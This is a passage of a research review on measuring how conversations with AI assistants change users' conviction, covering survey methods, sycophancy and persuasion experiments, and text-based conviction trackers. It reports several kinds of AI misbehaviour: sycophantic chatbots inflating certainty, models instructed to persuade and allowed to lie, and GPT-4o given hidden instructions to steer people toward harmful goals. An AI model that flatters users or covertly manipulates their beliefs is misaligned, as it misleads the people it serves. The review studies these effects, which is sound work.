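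Researchers often test for a difference in carryover and pool the ratings if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe, because under mild conditions the test has less power to detect carryover than a comparison of first ratings has to detect the treatment effect. They took real data on support for welfare spending, measured on a three-point scale, and subtracted 0.2 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen the questions in one order. The test did not detect this difference. They still favor these designs, and many of the published results they rechecked would hold under a plausible amount of carryover. But they want researchers to argue from the subject matter that carryover should be equal, and to report how large a difference in carryover would overturn the finding.

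### Asking people whether they have changed

An assistant could avoid repeated ratings by asking, "Has this conversation made you more or less sure?" Pollsters often ask questions like this, but the answers are poor evidence of change.

In 2017, a pollster asked 575 registered voters in Alabama how allegations of sexual misconduct had affected their support for Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Twenty-nine percent said the allegations made them *more* likely to support him. Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that many of these voters meant they supported him anyway. Psychologists call it response substitution when people answer the question they wish they had been asked. A user who is very sure about her supplement might likewise say the chat made her "more sure" when she only means she is very sure.

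To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock let some respondents state their current view before answering the question about change. If respondents had been using the change question to express that view, they would no longer need to. The share reporting any change fell by ten percentage points.

Memory is also a poor substitute for an earlier rating. Graham and Coppock cite research in which people misremembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If the migraine user is now at 85, she may sincerely recall starting at 80. People can also fail to notice changes that their own answers show. In one experiment with 965 students, Clifford and colleagues found that many of those whose answers had changed said their opinions had not.

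As a remedy, Graham and Coppock propose the *counterfactual format*. People first give their current attitude on an ordinary scale. They then answer the same question again after an instruction that begins "Imagine that you did not know about" and names the event or information. The difference between the two answers is the person's own estimate of how much the information mattered. People report each attitude separately, whereas the question about change requires them to work out both and compare them in their heads.

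Graham and Coppock checked both formats against randomized experiments in which only some people received a piece of information. In one case, the information was that a Democratic colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, of making inappropriate sexual comments. When asked about change, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, and most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, the accusation lowered support among Republicans by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect among Democrats, few of whom would have voted for him anyway. The counterfactual format gave drops of 1.07 points for Republicans and 0.49 for Democrats. It correctly showed a larger effect among Republicans, but understated that effect and overstated the one among Democrats.

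In 20 comparisons, covering ten pieces of information and two parties, the question about change gave the wrong direction 12 times and the counterfactual format 3 times. Some of the true effects were close to zero, so the direction of their estimates was partly luck. The paper originally said this applied to all three of the counterfactual format's mistakes, but the published *Errata* corrects this to two. The third is the Cornish case, where Democrats' estimate of their own change was clearly different from zero. The counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 6 comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore describe the counterfactual format as a measure of what people *believe* changed their minds.

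In a chat, the assistant could ask the migraine user how likely it is that the supplement stopped her attacks, and then what she would have said if they had never discussed it. Answers of 85 and 75 would mean she thinks the conversation raised her rating by ten points. The assistant doesn't need an earlier rating, so she has no first answer to stick to. The second question is also meant to isolate the conversation's effect, whereas a before-and-after difference would include the effect of anything else that happened, such as a good week. But she has to guess what she would have thought, and the assistant has no experiment to check a single user's guess against.

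### Ratings after every message

Moore and colleagues ran their experiments on a web platform called PersuasionTrace. American participants each held one conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-5, which the researchers instructed to argue for one side and allowed to lie. After every message from the model, participants rated their answer to the question "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" The analysis covers 255 conversations collected between January and May 2026.

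| Group | Conversations | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | The dialogue was about an unrelated topic |
| Standard | 32 | Four turns of text on a set claim |
| Personal | 106 | The claim was a decision from the participant's own life |
| Audio | 24 | Participants could speak, and heard spoken replies |
| Related beliefs | 84 | Participants also rated beliefs connected to the claim |

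A control participant might rate the claim "Social media are making people stupid" while discussing whether dogs are better than cats. This is a good design because control participants are subject to the same repeated questions and regression to the mean as everyone else. The standard, personal and audio groups all moved significantly further toward the persuader's side than the control group. But with the slider errors assumed earlier, the average change in a group of only nine people would be uncertain by about ten points either way, so the experiment is better evidence that the model persuaded people than of how much. The researchers also recruited some groups at different times and advise caution in comparing them.

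The two patterns of belief change come from the 84 conversations in the related-beliefs group, all about whether social media are making people stupid. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants by the shape of their ratings over time. On average, the 44 people in one cluster ended up only about 4 points closer to the persuader's side, while the 40 in the other ended up about 44 points closer, even after partly drifting back.

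An average change of 44 points is too large to be regression to the mean. The evidence for two types of people is weaker. The researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters, so it would have found two even if people varied smoothly, and they acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Participants who agreed more strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the cluster that moved a lot. They had more room to fall, and the highest first ratings were the most likely to contain upward errors. With only nine control conversations, it is hard to tell how the ratings of twenty or thirty unpersuaded people would have varied over the same few minutes.

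Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questioning may encourage people to keep their answers steady. If so, some of the 44 people whose ratings barely changed may have been sticking to their first number. The study can't show how many, because it did not compare people who gave a rating after every message with people who gave only two. The researchers call their findings on belief change provisional and say that larger samples are needed to separate subtler patterns.

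### How often to ask

With only a first and last rating, a researcher can't see which message changed someone's mind, and someone who went from 60 to 95 and back to 65 would look almost the same as someone who ignored the conversation. The timing of the last rating also matters. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock looked at 18 experiments that questioned people again later and found that effects after ten days were about half their original size, and that the effects of new information lasted better than those of a new framing of an issue. If the migraine user's 25-point rise were real and faded at that rate, she would be at about 72 ten days later.

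Asking after every exchange can show when a belief changed, but it would put twenty sliders in a forty-turn conversation. Few people who came for advice would put up with that. Those who did would be reminded twenty times that someone was measuring their belief in the supplement, and each answer would give them another number to stay consistent with.

To reduce the burden on each user, a developer could ask for ratings at only two or three randomly chosen points in the conversation. Averaging the answers over thousands of people would show how a belief typically changes. Asking some users only at the end would show how much the earlier questions had altered the others' final ratings. But the assistant would have only two or three ratings from the migraine user, each with a typical error of about 11 points.

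## How far conversations with AI move people's conviction

On the slider described in the previous section, one person's answer has to move about 31 points out of 100 before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. Most average changes in chatbot experiments are much smaller. A short chat with an agreeable assistant makes people a few points more extreme or more certain, while an assistant told to persuade can move some people much further. The studies also measured different things, which don't always change together. In one large experiment, people's choices became more moderate while their certainty rose.

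### Assistants that agree

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured how extreme people's attitudes were and how certain people felt in three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In it, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used one instructed to validate their views, and a third used one instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

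*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. A questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. An ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

A tracker would almost never detect a four-point rise in one person. On the slider from the previous section, about 4% of people with a true rise of that size would cross the 31-point threshold upward, compared with 2.5% of people whose certainty had not changed.

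In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. If health beliefs work the same way, citing only the favorable trials would strengthen the migraine user's conviction more than telling her that she knows her own body, which would mainly please her.

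*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on quarrels, with 2,405 participants in total. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than an interaction with a less sycophantic AI did. This is certainty in the sense of correctness. The result doesn't show how sure participants would have been without consulting an AI.

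The missing comparison matters because people may become surer just from discussing a subject. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, which is nearly a tenth of the scale and more than twice the certainty effect that Rathje and colleagues found. The average rise did not differ reliably between the sycophantic versions and one told to put accuracy first. Everyone talked to an AI, so the rise could have come from putting a view into words or from answering the same question twice.

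The accuracy-first version seemed to make people lose confidence more often. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary chatbot. However, the evidence for differences among the four versions weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

### Surer, but no closer to the truth

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 participants a task with a right answer. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and gave their guess a credence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, an AI running on GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

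Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the AI offers 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. If the person assumes that the AI picked the sequence at random from everything the true rule allows, it looks like good evidence for the guess, because the guess allows fewer sequences and so makes each one more probable. If 8-10-12 is ten times as probable under the guess, and the person initially thought the two rules equally likely, one such example raises their credence in the wrong rule to 91%, and a second raises it to 99%.

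Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability that users give to a hypothesis *h*. Each user states one hypothesis, choosing it with that probability, and the AI draws an example *d* from what the stated hypothesis predicts. Across all users, each example then turns up exactly as often as they already expected, with probability *p*(*d*). The average belief in *h* after updating is

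Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(*d*) · [*p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] = *p*(*h*),

which is what it was before. As a group, users have learned nothing about the rule. But an individual who keeps getting examples built around the same guess becomes more and more sure of it. This can happen to someone who reasons perfectly, as long as they don't realize that the AI is choosing examples to suit them.

The results broadly fit the theory:

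| How the AI chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group used an AI instructed to validate them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The group that lost the most confidence was also the most likely to find the rule, so a tracker that treated falling confidence as a bad sign would have ranked the most useful AI last.

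These confidence scores may refer to different beliefs, however, because participants could state a new guess in each round and the change in confidence compares the third guess with the first. Much of the 56.8-point fall may come from people who had given up a guess they liked and were unsure of its replacement. Also, 16.1% of participants who saw random sequences dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. The experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show whether the ordinary chatbot made people surer than they would have become on their own.

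Changes also varied widely between individuals. With the ordinary chatbot, the standard deviation of the changes was 22.7 points, more than four times the average rise. If users of a real assistant vary as much, a developer would need about 500 people for each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between them.

### Closer together and more certain

Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison without AI. Each participant completed ten of the thirty tasks. They had no chat for some tasks, talked to a ChatGPT-style chatbot for others, and for others talked to a more sycophantic version instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. In one task, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger after saying whether they were leaning toward a little or a lot.

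Without a chat, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts.

The researchers then asked about certainty in two ways. A participant who had sent $1 rated how certain they were that the best amount was within ten cents of $1. They also rated how certain they were that the right amount was below $1.50 rather than above it. The first question is about the exact choice and the second is about which side is right. The answers moved differently. This table gives the changes in standard deviations, relative to no chat:

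| | Gap between the two sides' choices | Certainty about one's own choice (tasks with no right answer) | Gap in certainty about which side is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.22 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.12 |

The −0.03 could easily be due to chance. The −0.07 is barely statistically significant, and after adjusting for differences among people and tasks, it shrinks to −0.05, which is not significant.

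Ordinary learning can make choices converge while certainty rises. Suppose the migraine user thinks her supplement prevents four attacks a month, her brother thinks it prevents none, and they are equally unsure of their figures. An assistant tells both of them about a trial that points to two. If *v* is the variance of each person's estimate and *w* is the variance of the trial's, the standard formula for combining uncertain estimates multiplies both the gap between the siblings and the variance of each estimate by

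*w* / (*v* + *w*).

If the trial's estimate is exactly as uncertain as theirs, this factor is one half. Her estimate becomes three attacks and his becomes one, and both have good reason to be more confident in their new estimates than in their old ones.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people's errors on tasks with a right answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after a chat with the ordinary chatbot, and choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. The researchers suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which supports this explanation, though the groups may differ in other ways.

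A single conviction score could miss these changes. After the trial, the migraine user would agree less strongly that the supplement works very well but be more certain of her estimate, and a score that averaged the two might show no change. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people on each side were becoming more certain that their side was right, which a tracker that recorded only their choices would miss. An estimate of a quantity can become both more moderate and more certain, but for a yes-or-no claim such as "the supplement stopped my migraines", moving from 80% toward 50% means becoming less certain of the claim.

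The findings of Conlon and Schwardmann and of Rathje and colleagues conflict less than they appear to from their titles. In both experiments, an ordinary chatbot did not push people toward extremes, and one explicitly told to be sycophantic had worse effects. The remaining difference may come from the topics, since gun control is closer to most people's identities than how to split $3. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on topics tied to identity. Batista and Griffiths's rule task differs in another way, because apart from the opening 2-4-6, participants saw only evidence the AI selected.

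### What a single reply can do

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a single AI response rather than a conversation. They varied how detailed the response was and how confident it sounded, and asked about both factual claims and opinions. On average, ratings moved toward the AI's side by 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 points on opinions. These are before-and-after changes with no control group, since all participants read AI responses. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so some of the movement there was people learning the answer.

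The average shift was 15 points, but few people shifted by about that much. Most shifts were between 0 and 25 points, and a smaller cluster near 50 came from people who had switched to the AI's side. Wu and colleagues call such a switch a *flip*. Flips were less common than reinforcement and weakening combined.

The AI's tone affected people's stance and the strength of their belief differently. Their ratings moved 10.6 points toward the AI's answer when it hedged, 15.6 when it stated the answer plainly, and 13.2 when it used phrases such as "undoubtedly". The plain tone also made people more likely to change sides than hedging did. The emphatic tone did not, although it moved ratings more than hedging. Responses with more facts, statistics and citations moved ratings further and made people more likely to change sides.

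Participants shifted more when their first rating was within 25 points of the middle of the scale. The migraine user, at 60, would be in this group. When participants answered again, the slider showed them their first rating, which may have kept some of them close to it, so the true shifts could be larger.

### Assistants told to persuade

The largest changes come from assistants that try to change someone's mind. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues described earlier, 40 of 84 people moved an average of 44 points toward the persuader's side. If those changes were real, a tracker with a 31-point threshold would detect about four in five of them.

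In the best-known example of lasting persuasion by AI, from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, relative to a control group that discussed something else, and the effect had not faded two months later. For someone who started at 80, a 20% drop is 16 points, which is large for an average but only half of what one person would have to move.

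In January 2026, Costello and a larger team reported that GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it could lower it. Participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with the model, which had instructions to argue either for or against it. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Still, a tracker can't assume that persuasion moves users toward the truth, even over a single conversation.

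*Just the Facts* (2026), a replication of the 2024 experiment, tests whether explaining a belief before rating it affects the first rating. In the original procedure, people rated their belief just after explaining the evidence for it. Explaining a belief can prompt reflection or expose gaps in understanding, so it may affect both the first rating and the change measured from it. The replication has some participants give the rating first. The order could also matter in an ordinary chat. If the migraine user describes her headache diary before she sees the slider, she might not answer 60.

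People's reactions to persuasion may also depend on how extreme their views already are. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political point of view. Judging by the transcripts, people with moderate views were more easily convinced, and some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers call this exploratory. If it holds up, the same counterargument could lower one user's conviction and raise another's, and averaging across users would hide both changes.

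Researchers don't agree on how quickly such changes fade. The effects in the survey experiments Coppock reviewed shrank by about half in ten days, while the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short discussions made people judge behavior more leniently or more strictly, depending on which way the chatbot argued. At least two weeks later, the shifts relative to a control group had grown. A tracker that automatically moved an old estimate back toward its starting point would therefore be accurate for only some beliefs.

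### Beliefs over weeks of use

Very few studies have followed the same people's beliefs over weeks of talking to an AI, and those that have assigned the conversations instead of observing ordinary use. A three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is one of the most informative because it compared several kinds of assistant. It found that a sycophantic assistant left people no more certain than a neutral one did. This result suggests that the small increases in certainty after a single chat don't necessarily accumulate over repeated chats.

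*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording conviction over time. In the study, 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with an AI once a week for four weeks, each keeping the same topic and model throughout. After every session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they still held to their initial arguments (*conviction stability*) and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Developers could use the resulting 3,080 conversations, each with a conviction rating, to test conviction trackers.

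The sessions were unlike ordinary use, though. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message, and on-screen cards encouraged them to challenge the AI. The AI had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and never let them change the subject. The study had no comparison group without an AI, so a trend over the four weeks could have other causes, such as participants growing tired of the same debate. The question about changed opinions is also a kind that Graham and Coppock found unreliable. The final dataset includes only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered. If those who left were the ones who most disliked being challenged, the dataset overstates how open people are to persuasion.

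*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), another month-long study, tracked what participants wrote while judging the accuracy of news with an AI's help. Expressions of agreement with the AI rose from just over a fifth of their conversational behavior in the first session to 28.5% in week four, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Participants may have agreed more often because they were more convinced, because they had learned that the AI was usually right, or because they wanted to finish sooner.

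Most other long studies of chatbots measure the relationship between user and machine. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) had people talk to a chatbot once a week for a month and report how they perceived it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a study that followed 28 new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks and a four-week experiment with ChatGPT. These projects measured outcomes such as attraction to the chatbot, self-disclosure, loneliness and emotional dependence. They show that researchers can keep people answering questions for months, and adding two or three questions about a specific belief would have taken little extra effort. The logs of delusional users cover long stretches of real use, but nobody asked those users how sure they were along the way.

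## Inferring conviction from what users write

When nobody has asked a user how sure she is, a tracker must infer this from the conversation. It can score the wording of her messages. It can have a language model read the transcript and label her beliefs or predict how they have changed. Or it can examine activations, the internal numbers that the assistant's model computes as it processes her text. Each approach provides some information, but not enough to place one person reliably on a scale from 0 to 100. In a test against people's own ratings, the most accurate model was typically off by about 20 points, even though it was given each person's starting position.

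### Certainty in the wording

Writers use hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" to avoid committing fully to a claim, and intensifiers such as "definitely" to stress their commitment. They also give the source of a belief with evidence claims such as "my headache diary shows", "my neurologist told me" or "I read online". The simplest tracker counts these expressions. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that psychologists have used since the 1990s, has one word list for tentative language and another for certainty, and reports how much of a text matches each.

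Counting certainty and doubt words can misjudge conviction because it ignores grammar. "I'm not certain it was the supplement" would count as certainty, and "I have no doubt" would count as doubt. In "I definitely want to know if it was the supplement", "definitely" applies to the wish to know. The migraine user's firmest sentence, "the supplement is what stopped them", contains no certainty words. Many linguists also consider "it must have been the supplement" a weaker claim than "it was the supplement", because "must" signals a conclusion from indirect evidence. Counting "must" as a certainty word would therefore rank those two sentences in the wrong order.

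Claims that cite evidence are also hard to score. A user who writes "My neurologist says it was the supplement" might trust the neurologist completely or might be passing on an opinion she doesn't share.

A developer could ask a language model to read a whole sentence and score how confident the writer sounds, from 0 to 100. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with people's ratings of the same sentences. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a score directly, its mean squared error was 183, which means it was typically off by about 13.5 points. A much smaller model that they trained on human ratings had a mean squared error of 51, or a typical error of about 7 points. It also scored a set of answers in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took about 11 minutes.

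These figures come from unusually clear examples. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences, discarded ratings that were far from the average for that level of confidence, and dropped every sentence with fewer than three ratings left. Only 1,622 sentences remained, so the test leaves out most of the wording that readers disagreed about. Language models had written all the sentences as answers to factual questions. The 7 points therefore measure how well the small model predicts how confident a sentence sounds to readers, which could be quite different from how sure a human writer is.

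Disagreement among readers about how confident a statement sounds is useful information. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence that readers perceive in a statement as a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and for a given mean, a larger sum *α* + *β* means that readers agree more closely. If "I think it was the supplement" has *α* = 6 and *β* = 4, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is about 15 points. With *α* = 60 and *β* = 40, the mean is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only about 5 points. A tracker that stored only the mean would treat a vague phrase and a precise one as equally informative. The paper studied answers from language models, but a tracker could represent users' messages in the same way.

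Rough labels can be good enough for describing groups. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify Reddit comments on 135 moral dilemmas as certain or uncertain. They needed only the share of certain comments on each side, so random mistakes would partly cancel. They then showed these shares to some of their 2,159 participants, who changed their verdict or became less confident in 10.6% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Of those who had room to become more confident, 25.6% did, compared with 8.6% in the control group. An assistant that told the migraine user how sure other people sounded could therefore change the conviction it was trying to track.

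### Five rewrites that would mislead a tracker

The migraine user could express much the same belief in ways that score very differently, or sound certain of something she doubts. The credences in this table are invented:

| What she writes | How it might score | What she might believe |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry if this is silly, but could it maybe have been the supplement?" | Unsure | 95%; she is being polite |
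| "Write a story in which Maya knows beyond all doubt that the supplement cured her." | Very sure | 60%; the certainty is Maya's |
| "Oh sure, a $12 capsule definitely fixed what three neurologists couldn't." | Very sure | 10%; she is being sarcastic |
| "Supplement stop my migraine." | Very sure | 60%; she is writing in a second language and doesn't know many hedges |
| "What dose should I take next month?" | Nothing, or agreement | Anything |

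Politeness is especially likely to mislead a tracker over a long conversation. As the user gets comfortable with the assistant, she may stop apologizing and softening her claims. The tracker would then record rising conviction when only her politeness had changed, and comparing her messages with her earlier ones wouldn't correct the error.

That comparison would help more with second-language writing, because a person's command of English changes slowly. In 1997, Ken Hyland and John Milton compared exam essays by school leavers in Hong Kong and Britain. The Hong Kong students, who were writing in a second language, used a narrower range of expressions for doubt and certainty and made firmer claims. A tracker with one scale for everyone would tend to overestimate how sure such writers are. Other learners may put "I think" before every sentence out of habit, and the tracker would tend to underestimate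 how sure they are.

A tracker can't simply ignore fiction. In their study of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues revised their instructions to a language model many times so that it would distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Yet one of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A tracker that discarded everything resembling a story in that conversation might have missed the change.

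Sarcasm often depends on context. A model that has read the user's earlier complaints about supplement companies is more likely to recognize it than a word list is, but the user may never have written down the relevant context.

The question about dosage is probably the most typical of the five, since people mostly write to an assistant to get something done. It suggests that she plans to keep taking the supplement, which she might do even at a credence of 30% if it is cheap and harmless. A scorer should be able to return "no evidence" for a message like this instead of being forced to give a number. The tracker can then determine how to carry the previous estimate forward.

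### When a model checks the claim instead of the belief

To judge how strongly a user believes something, a language model has to set aside whether the belief is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this in ten open-weight models with a simple question: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer was always yes. Half of the 1,000 statements used for X were false, and the models' accuracy was on average 28 percentage points lower on those than on the true ones.

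The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points in the opposite direction, because the models were less likely to confirm that a user doubted something true.

The cause seems to be that the models checked whether the claim was correct instead of answering the question they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, 42.9% of responses mainly did this. When the claim was false, those responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. When the researchers told the models not to fact-check, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% across four ways of stating a belief, including "I believe" and "I am certain". Requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%.

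The five largest models failed mostly with the most confident users. When users said they were anywhere from 0% to 80% confident in a claim, these models confirmed that level of confidence at least 73% of the time, whether the claim was true or false. When users said they were "100% confident", accuracy on false claims fell by 18% to 48%, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. These models were therefore worst at acknowledging when users were completely sure of something false, and those are the users a developer looking for delusion wants to find.

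Nguyen and Salim didn't test the large commercial models or conversations longer than one message, and they asked a yes-or-no question instead of grading conviction. But the remedy is easy enough to use anyway. A developer can tell the LLM judge to ignore whether the claim is true, then check its scores on true and false beliefs separately. Even with that instruction, the models in the experiment misjudged about one in five false beliefs.

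### How wording changes the assistant's reply

How a user words a belief can also change the assistant's reply. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (ACL 2026) took 3,462 facts and worded a false version of each in 19 ways. For example, "London is the capital of France" became "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London". After each statement, they asked a model whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted the model as following the user only if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and as keeping to its own knowledge if it gave the reverse answers. They excluded facts that a model got wrong without any prompting.

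On average across 16 models, the wording of a false statement significantly affected how often they followed it. Models followed it more often if it came as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), in formal language, with an appeal to authority or emotion, or in the tone people use with small children. They followed it less often if the user said it "might" be true, phrased it as a question, or attributed it to someone else. Adding "definitely" had no significant effect.

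These results measure whether a model accepts a claim, not its estimate of how sure the user is. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive forms, but it doesn't express a belief, and a model that answers yes may only be following the supposition. Larger models in two of the three families were harder to sway, and the largest in the study are probably much smaller than those behind popular assistants, so those assistants may be harder to sway too. But every model tested could already give the right answer. No model has the right answer to what stopped one user's migraines, so an assistant might accept her account more readily.

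A user's wording could therefore add to the tendency, seen in WildChat, for users and assistants to borrow each other's phrases. If the migraine user writes "remember that the supplement stopped my migraines", the assistant may repeat the claim as settled, and she may then repeat it back. A tracker would record several flat assertions, even though the repetition started because she phrased the claim as a command instead of hedging it.

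### Labels for delusional messages

A language model can also read whole conversations and label them. Moore and colleagues did this with the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, because 391,562 messages were too many to read by hand. They defined 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal intent" and "the assistant claims it is sentient". A version of Google's Gemini 3 then read each message, together with the three before it, and scored how well it matched each code from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, or at least 9 for codes that needed more caution. This method labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking.

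To check the labels, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, with three people rating each. They report agreement as kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The model and the human majority agreed on 77.9% of the messages. But the model said yes to 53.4% of them and the humans to 34.1%, so they would have agreed on about 48.9% by chance. Kappa is therefore

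κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.57.

Agreement varied considerably among the codes. The people used a version of kappa for three raters:

| Code | Messages | Model and human majority | Among the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 codes | 560 | 0.566 | 0.613 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 20 | 0.400 | 0.529 |
| User implies the assistant is sentient | 20 | 0.423 | 0.341 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 20 | 0.800 | 0.856 |

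Explicit statements, such as a wish to die, seem easier to label than delusions, though the figures for individual codes are rough because each is based on only 20 messages. Even trained readers who had written the definitions often disagreed about delusions, so some of the model's apparent errors may be matters of judgment.

Matches were also much more common in the check than in ordinary conversation, because the model had flagged half of the messages. Of the 280 messages chosen at random, it flagged 49, and the human majority agreed with only 19 of those flags (39%). A tracker that acted on every flag in ordinary messages would be wrong about 60% of the time. The researchers recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for people to read.

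The label for delusional thinking depends on what a user believes, not how strongly they believe it. The definition requires an idea that is impossible or extremely implausible, and it excludes common beliefs such as astrology, even if they are false. The migraine user could be completely certain about her supplement and never meet this definition. Another user could write "I think I may be able to see the future" and clearly meet it despite the hedge. The score from 0 to 10 doesn't measure conviction either, because it grades how well a message fits the definition. An unmistakable example of delusional thinking scores 10, even though the person who wrote it might have doubts.

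Counting labels over time doesn't measure conviction either. If 5% of a user's messages match a label in March and 30% in April, she may have become surer, or she may be talking about the subject more. Clinicians rate the latter separately, as preoccupation. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and a single message can't show whether a belief is fixed. A transcript might, if the user is given a good counterargument and explains what she thinks of it.

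A developer could adapt the method by replacing the label with a grade of conviction. The instructions might borrow the conviction anchors of the Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale and add a "no evidence" option. But the logs don't include users' own ratings to check the grades against. The logs also come from a small, self-selected group, and one person wrote or received 31% of the messages.

### Predicting how far a belief has moved

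In PUPPET, a dataset from Shen and colleagues, 1,035 people each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the question with GPT-4o. In four of the six versions of the experiment, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer people toward a harmful or a beneficial goal. Ratings moved an average of 15.7 points up or down.

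The researchers first tried existing methods for detecting manipulation, using GPT-4o to give every conversation nine scores from earlier work. Eight of the scores barely correlated with how far people's ratings moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, correlated at 0.14 and so accounted for about 2% of the variation. These methods may still detect deception or pressure in the text accurately, since people can ignore a manipulative message or change their minds because of an honest one.

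Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating. These predictions were better, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. The two sets of correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the detectors only had to match the size of a change, while the models also had to get its direction right.

The best correlation, 0.46, means that the predictions account for 0.46², or about 21%, of the variation in how people changed. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If predictions are on the right scale, their typical error is

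22 × √(1 − 0.46²) ≈ 20 points.

A tracker that predicted the average change for everyone would have a typical error of 22 points. So reading the conversation made the predictions only about a tenth more accurate. This table compares the models, without information about participants' backgrounds, to a tracker that always predicts no change:

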